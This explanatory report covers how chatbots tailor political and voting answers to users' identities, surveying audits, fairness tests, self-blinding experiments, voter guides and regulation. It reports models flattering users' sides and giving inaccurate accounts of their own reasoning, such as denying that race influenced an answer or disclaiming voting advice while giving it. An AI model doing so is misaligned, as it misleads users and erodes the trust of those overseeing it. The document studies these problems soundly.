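The gap between a model's answers through the API and in the product varies from model to model. Kirgis and colleagues' study of delusions used 56 conversations of 20 turns each, half through the API and half in ChatGPT, where research assistants copied every message by hand. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the product, where it referred users to outside help 40 times as often. For ChatGPT-5, the gap was smaller and in the opposite direction. The study had only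 14 conversations for each combination of model and access method, and none was about elections, but its results show that researchers can't assume a correction that works for one model will work for another.

Wang and colleagues made a much larger comparison, sending the same prompts to seven systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google through both the API and the app, within seconds of each other and with memory switched off. Averaged over nine standard tests, scores were 3.4 points higher through the API. The largest gap came from a test of sycophancy that gives the model a person's account of a personal conflict, then a version with the moral roles reversed. A model that sides with the writer both times is agreeing with whoever asks. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28.4 points better on this test through the API than in the Claude app. An API audit could therefore understate the political sycophancy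 that app users experience.

Even the ranking of two models can depend on whether they are tested through the API or the chat product. On a test of social stereotypes, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT-5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% to 91.5%) but lower in ChatGPT (90.8% to 93.9%). Adding published copies of the products' system prompts to the API requests barely reduced the average absolute gap between API and product scores, from 6.5 to 6.4 points. Wang and colleagues can't be certain that the API and the product always used the same version of a model, because the companies don't disclose this. In a smaller comparison of seven models on psychological questionnaires, *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) reports lower hostility scores through the API.

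Products are also less consistent than the API. Two answers to the same question differed in correctness 5.2% of the time in the products and 3.1% of the time through the API. A researcher who measures the noise floor through the API and subtracts it from a gap found in a product will therefore overstate the skew.

Results also go out of date quickly. Kirgis and colleagues compared their October 2025 API results for ChatGPT-5 with those of an earlier project that used the same prompts in August. In August, harmful behaviour was about ten times as common as helpful behaviour, and by October the ratio had roughly reversed. OpenAI labels this access point "latest" and can change the model behind it, so an audit should use a dated version where one exists.

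A model's responses can change suddenly on a single topic. AI Watchman, a project by Metaxa and Engler, asks models about hundreds of subjects every week. In September 2025, GPT-5's refusals on abortion seemed to rise while the Texas legislature was debating a bill on abortion medication, then fell back a week later. If a researcher had tested the farmer that week and the teacher the next, the change would have looked like an effect of identity.

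Several projects now keep such records for elections. The LLM Election Observatory at MIT asks several chatbots a fixed set of questions about the 2026 midterms every few days, varying the user's location, party and identity (Abazorius, 2026, *Q&A*). It follows a study of the 2024 election in which researchers added phrases such as "I am a Republican" or "I am a woman" to the questions (MIT CSAIL, *Peering inside political AI*). Voting Monitor's *2026 Senate Toss-Ups* tracks consumer AI products daily and has collected about 275,000 answers on individual races.

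Fixed questions let researchers compare results across weeks and identities. The Algorithms+Elections Project nevertheless cites the Observatory as an example of an audit that doesn't reflect how people use chatbots. The Project's own method uses questions sent from real accounts, which capture what real users see. Its results are harder to compare, because each account has a different history and nobody can return an account to its pre-election state to ask the same question again.

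## When tailoring is fair, and what reduces stereotyped answers

An audit can show that a chatbot answers farmers and teachers differently, but not whether it should. People often mention who they are because they want the chatbot to take it into account. A student who states their family's income wants colleges the family can afford, and a vegetarian doesn't want to mention their diet every time they ask for a recipe.

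Group averages can also make recommendations more accurate. Suppose Party A suits 75% of users with a certain description and Party B suits the rest. A chatbot given only that description would be right 75% of the time if it recommended Party A to all of them, and 50% of the time if it picked a party at random.

But the errors all fall on atypical members of the group, who also get the typical answer about schools and taxes, and get it from every chatbot that has learned the same association. Users can rarely see this happening, and asking the chatbot is little help, because the reply is often that race had no influence on an answer when it did. Tailoring can also harm public debate. Two citizens who disagree about a tax need roughly the same account of its effects, and a chatbot that gives each of them only the facts their side likes makes the disagreement harder to settle.

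Once users say which policies they want, their description of themselves adds little. The argument for relying on group averages is therefore strongest where asking users what they want is impractical, which is seldom true for a chatbot.

### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) proposed a test in *Counterfactual Fairness*. A decision about a person is fair if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group:

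P(Ŷ with A set to a = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ with A set to a′ = y | X = x, A = a)

Here A is the protected attribute, such as race. The person's actual group is a, and a′ is any other group. X is everything else known about the person, and Ŷ is the decision. The equation has to hold for every possible decision y. "Set to" refers to a causal model, in which changing the attribute also changes whatever the attribute affects.

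For a chatbot, the simplest version is to change one word in the prompt and compare the distributions of answers. Suppose a user says they oppose abortion, and their religious upbringing led them to that opinion. Changing only the word for their religion leaves the opinion in place, while the full definition would change the opinion too. A voting advice application that matches users purely on their opinions therefore passes the word swap but can fail the full test, although most people would call it fair. A weakness of the word swap is that it leaves other hints about identity in the prompt, such as a mention of a gospel choir.

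### Four requests

When a Muslim asks which party is toughest on crime, the answer depends on the parties' programmes and on what "toughest" means, perhaps longer sentences or more police. Replacing "Muslim" with "Christian" changes neither. A model might assume that a Muslim user fears police discrimination and add a warning about the toughest party. Even if well meant, the warning would fail the word-swap test, and the user hasn't said whether they want to support that party or avoid it.

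When asked what tariffs did, the chatbot should give a conservative and a socialist the same estimates for prices, jobs and imports, and report the same disagreements among economists. It could still choose a farming example for a farmer.

A socialist who asks whom to vote for is a different case, because the label is evidence of what the user wants. A conservative would need a different answer. Kusner and colleagues designed their test for protected attributes, and applying it to political beliefs would rule out good advice. The label can still mislead, since socialists disagree about issues such as nuclear power, and where several left-wing parties compete, it doesn't show which one the user would prefer. In Japan, models often picked the Communists even when other parties took the same position on the user's issue. A better reply would describe the parties on the left and ask which issues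 matter most to the user.

The hardest case is a Black student who asks which colleges to apply to. Some students mention their race because they want to hear about historically Black colleges or Black students' graduation rates. Others mention it in passing and want the same list as anyone with their grades. If the chatbot keeps the five colleges that fit the student's grades and adds two historically Black ones, explaining why, the student loses nothing. If it replaces two of the five, the student may never hear of a college that would have suited them. The word-swap test, which changes only the stated identity, counts both answers as unfair because they differ from a White student's list, even though only the second leaves out colleges that fit.

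The four requests suggest different rules for different content. Facts about the world should be the same for every user, and so should descriptions of what groups think, although a poll of Muslims on sentencing doesn't show what a particular Muslim user thinks. Advice can vary with the user's goals. A stated identity matters to advice only as far as it reveals those goals or changes the user's options, for example by making them eligible for a scholarship for Black students.

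People who accept these rules can still disagree, for example, about whether mentioning an identity amounts to asking for tailored advice. Someone who thinks it usually does will want the chatbot to include the historically Black colleges on the list from the start, while someone more worried about stereotypes will want it to ask first.

Another dispute concerns emphasis. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* says ChatGPT's personalisation settings "don't change the facts" but help tailor how ChatGPT communicates them. In practice, it is hard to tailor an answer without changing which facts the user receives. A short answer about tariffs has room for only a few effects, so a chatbot might tell one user about steel jobs and another about the price of washing machines. In the experiment by Fu and colleagues, models left out one side's facts about twice as often once they had the user's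 political profile. A reasonable minimum is to give every user the main effects on both sides, in whatever order.

### Asking about policies instead of identity

A chatbot that asks users about policies has less need to guess their views. In *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting*, Zhu, Hartland and colleagues (2025) tested such a chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o, with 331 people in Germany before the 2024 European election. Users could first ask anything about the election. They then chose the parties and topics that interested them, and the chatbot presented ten policy statements one at a time. After each reply, it explained how the user's position compared with those of the chosen parties, and at the end it ranked the parties.

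Participants found the chatbot intuitive and informative, and those with less education were more likely to feel informed. But only 39% responded to all ten statements, in sessions that lasted about ten minutes. This is the main drawback of asking users questions, and paid participants probably have more patience than ordinary users. The sample also leaned left, and 88% had already used the Wahl-O-Mat, compared with an estimated 37% of eligible voters.

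Zhu and colleagues measured how people experienced the chatbot, so a participant who felt well informed may have received an incorrect ranking. The model had no party documents to consult. It ranked only the parties the user had selected, so the ranking could not include a party the user hadn't considered. The Dutch and German tests also showed that a model can name the wrong party even when the voter's policy views are available to it.

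### Hiding the identity from the model

A developer might instead tell the model to ignore the user's identity. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, found that this works badly. They adapted 65 scenarios from a dataset by Tamkin and colleagues, in which a model had to approve or reject something for a person, such as a loan or a promotion. They presented each one with every combination of two genders and four races, which made 520 prompts, and once with neither gender nor race. They scored the answers as

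response = log [p(yes) / p(no)]

and measured how far each answer was from the answer to the version without race and gender, which they call the blinded answer:

| Instruction | Average distance, Qwen2.5 7B | Average distance, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Don't discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Decide as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
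| Answer a version rewritten without them | 3.81 | 7.25 |

A distance of 1.34 would raise an even chance of "yes" to 79%, and a distance of 3.85 would raise it to 98%. Neither would necessarily reverse a decision if the model already gave one answer a probability close to 100%.

Every instruction moved the answers further from the blinded ones, even though the instructions partly reduced the differences between groups. Both can happen because an instruction can make yes answers more likely for everyone, so some of the added distance may come from the extra text and not from race or gender. Still, three of the four instructions left a significant bias in favour of Black people in both models. The rewritten version removed the significant group differences, but the original was still in the model's context, and the answers stayed far from the blinded ones.

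Christian and Mazor then gave the models a tool for sending a prompt to a fresh copy of themselves. A model could remove the person's race and gender, send the rest and read the copy's answer before giving its own. They call this self-blinding. The copy never receives the information, unlike a model that is told to ignore it.

Given the choice, the models used the tool in at most 35% of cases, and almost never when told not to discriminate. When told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 still left gendered pronouns in 33% of its calls, and Qwen did so in 78%. When the researchers supplied correctly edited calls along with the copy's answers, both models mostly adopted those answers. The distance fell below its starting level, and no group had a significant advantage.

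A second experiment is closer to political sycophancy. It used 60 disputes, such as roommates arguing over dirty dishes, and always gave the model both sides' accounts in full. Only the order and the labels "my side" and "their side" changed. Both models strongly favoured the user. Telling GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic made it favour the other person instead, by 5.94 on the same logarithmic scale. When the model saw an answer from a copy of itself that didn't depend on which side was the user's, the bias shrank but remained significant. GPT-4.1 adopted the copy's answer 83% of the time when that answer favoured the user and 76% when it didn't.

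Christian and Mazor call this remaining bias knowing or intentional. The evidence shows that the label still affected the answer after the model had received the blinded answer, but this could happen without any intention. Their method leaves a record of the edited prompt and the copy's reply, which anyone with access can read.

That record could also make disclosure more reliable. A chatbot could get a blinded list of colleges for the Black student, add others and label them as additions made because of race. This would be better evidence than the model's own account of its reasons. Self-blinding requires at least one extra answer per question, so the user waits longer. It would suit the questions about crime and tariffs but not the socialist's, because it would remove information needed to give the advice. It also can't correct a baseline lean, because the copy shares it. Neither experiment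 involved parties or elections.

### Memory, steering and refusal

One remedy is for users to turn memory off. This removes old hints about their politics, but also the dietary needs and half-finished projects that make memory useful. It does nothing about an identity stated in the current chat. Since memory barely changed the average slant of answers in real accounts, most users would gain little political balance from turning it off.

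Developers can also correct the model's internal representation of the user, but in the tests by Neplenbroek and colleagues this worked mainly for people who had stated their identity.

Refusing to give voting advice prevents bad recommendations, and University of Copenhagen researchers consider chatbots unsuitable for election advice. Erikson (2026), in *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let’s Regulate Accordingly*, objects that ordinary voting advice applications mostly attract educated people interested in politics. A chatbot can explain the choices to someone who doesn't know where to begin, and a blanket refusal takes that help away. Erikson also notes that Claude and ChatGPT often say they can't give voting advice and then suggest a party or candidate anyway.

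### Voter guides with checked sources

To help voters, developers can have a chatbot search a fixed set of documents and answer from the passages it finds, rather than rely on what it learned about the parties in training. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation. Three research teams have tested voter guides that use such documents.

In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher (2025) randomly gave Californians either the official digital voter guide for the November 2024 ballot measures or a chatbot with access to that guide. Both groups had the same information, so any difference between them should come from the chatbot format. Ash and colleagues surveyed participants in three waves around election day, which let them check what people still knew later. Those with the chatbot answered in-depth questions better and were less overconfident. The chatbot also made finding information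 seem easier for people who knew less to begin with. It had no clear effect on whether people said they had voted or how they voted.

The Stanford team's guide used data from Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan encyclopedia of US elections. Stanford University's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes an experiment with 2,474 voters in California and Texas. Compared with people who used their own preferred source, those with the guide reported a stronger intention to vote and less hostility towards the other party, and they chose candidates closer to their policy preferences. The guide differed from those sources in both format and information, so this comparison can't separate the effects of the two. An intention to vote is also weaker evidence than turnout, on which BallotBot had no clear effect.

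*Chatbot-Driven Voting Aid Applications Increase Knowledge about Party Positions* (2025) reports three experiments in which young adults used a chatbot that drew on official party documents. Their knowledge of the parties' positions improved, but the effects on their voting preferences were weaker.

These outcomes concern what voters learned and how they planned to vote, not whether users with different identities received different answers. A chatbot that uses good documents to look up every party's position on corporate donations should be less likely to name the party it most associates with the subject. But the documents don't describe what a Muslim or a farmer wants, so the chatbot can still rely on a stereotype.

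Even a purpose-built voting guide can fail without checked sources. Before the Dutch local elections of March 2026, people complained about false information from voting aids including keus.nl, which was built on Claude, and its creator took it offline. In the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Bikker (ChristenUnie)* (2026), a set of parliamentary questions and answers, the interior minister wrote that such tools remain unreliable even with very strict instructions.

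### How OpenAI and Anthropic test for political bias

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) sets the standard that ChatGPT should have no political bias in any direction. The company wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions of each topic ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 then graded the answers from 0 to 1 for five faults:

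- dismissing the user's political viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side where several legitimate views exist
- declining a political question without good reason

The GPT-5 models had bias scores about 30% lower than earlier models. Neutral and mildly slanted questions produced little bias. Charged questions produced a moderate amount, and charged liberal questions had the largest effect. OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, but that total includes responses such as recipes and computer code. If one response in a hundred concerned politics, 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political ones.

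Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) defines even-handedness as giving opposing viewpoints equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis. The company tested for this with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. One prompt in a pair might ask for help with a Democratic position on health care, and the other for help with the Republican one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two answers were equally helpful, whether they acknowledged opposing views and whether the tested model had refused.

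Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% for even-handedness and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%, compared with 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. The comparison isn't quite equal, because Anthropic ran Claude, Grok and Llama with their system prompts and GPT-5 and Gemini without one. Anthropic found that system prompts can noticeably affect the scores. Using Claude as the grader seems to matter less. GPT-5 agreed with Claude's even-handedness judgements 92% of the time, while human graders agreed with each other 85% of the time in a similar test.

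Neither test isolates the user's identity. OpenAI's published examples change the slant of the question but don't identify the user, and Anthropic's pairs change the viewpoint of the request. A counterfactual test would keep the request the same and change only the person. This matters because a model could flatter both sides and still get a perfect score for even-handedness, as long as its one-sided answers were equally good. Anthropic's separate measure of opposing views would detect some of this, and OpenAI's penalty for amplifying the user's stance addresses it more directly. OpenAI's separate test with names does change the user, but it measures gender stereotypes, not political ones.

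Later updates keep the same approach. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) reports scores of 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6, and announces an outside review that includes political conversations. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), updated in October, repeats the commitment to objectivity by default and refers to the 2025 evaluation but gives no new scores.

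### Rules and proposals

After testing four chatbots in October 2025, the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, called on providers to prevent people from using their systems for voting advice. It also argued that systems that give such advice should meet the European Union's requirements for high-risk AI, including those on accuracy and consistency.

The EU's AI Act classes systems as high-risk if people use them to influence how others vote. It is less clear whether this covers a general chatbot that gives voting advice only when asked, though researchers told Euronews that it could. The Dutch minister was more cautious, writing in March 2026 that national law offered too little basis for regulating other chatbots as voting aids. No Dutch body had the power to act against unreliable ones, so the ministry was talking to providers and warning voters. The high-risk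 rules were due in August 2026, but the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment had postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028.

Since 10 October 2025, EU rules have required advertisers to label political advertisements and follow limits on targeting people by their personal data, as Ministerie van BZK's *Reactie op adviezen aan BZK over de gemeenteraadsverkiezing op 18 maart 2026* (2026) explains. These rules would matter if a party paid for a place in a chatbot's answers, but an unpaid answer that leans towards the user's presumed party is not an advertisement. The Digital Services Act also requires very large online platforms to reduce risks to elections.

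In July 2025, President Trump signed an order that bars US federal agencies from buying AI systems that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas", according to Fortune (2025). The order applies to government purchases, so it doesn't set a standard for the advice a company's chatbot gives voters, but it may influence companies that want government contracts.

Brazil has gone furthest, with its Superior Electoral Tribunal banning all chatbot voting advice in March 2026. Erikson considers the ban too broad and would instead require companies to adopt internal policies on voting advice and submit both the policies and the advice to independent audits. These audits would not prescribe a right way to vote, but the auditors would still have to choose a standard for unbiased advice. If they checked only whether the advice matched the user's policy views, they could miss a chatbot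 that describes the same party differently to a Muslim and a Christian.
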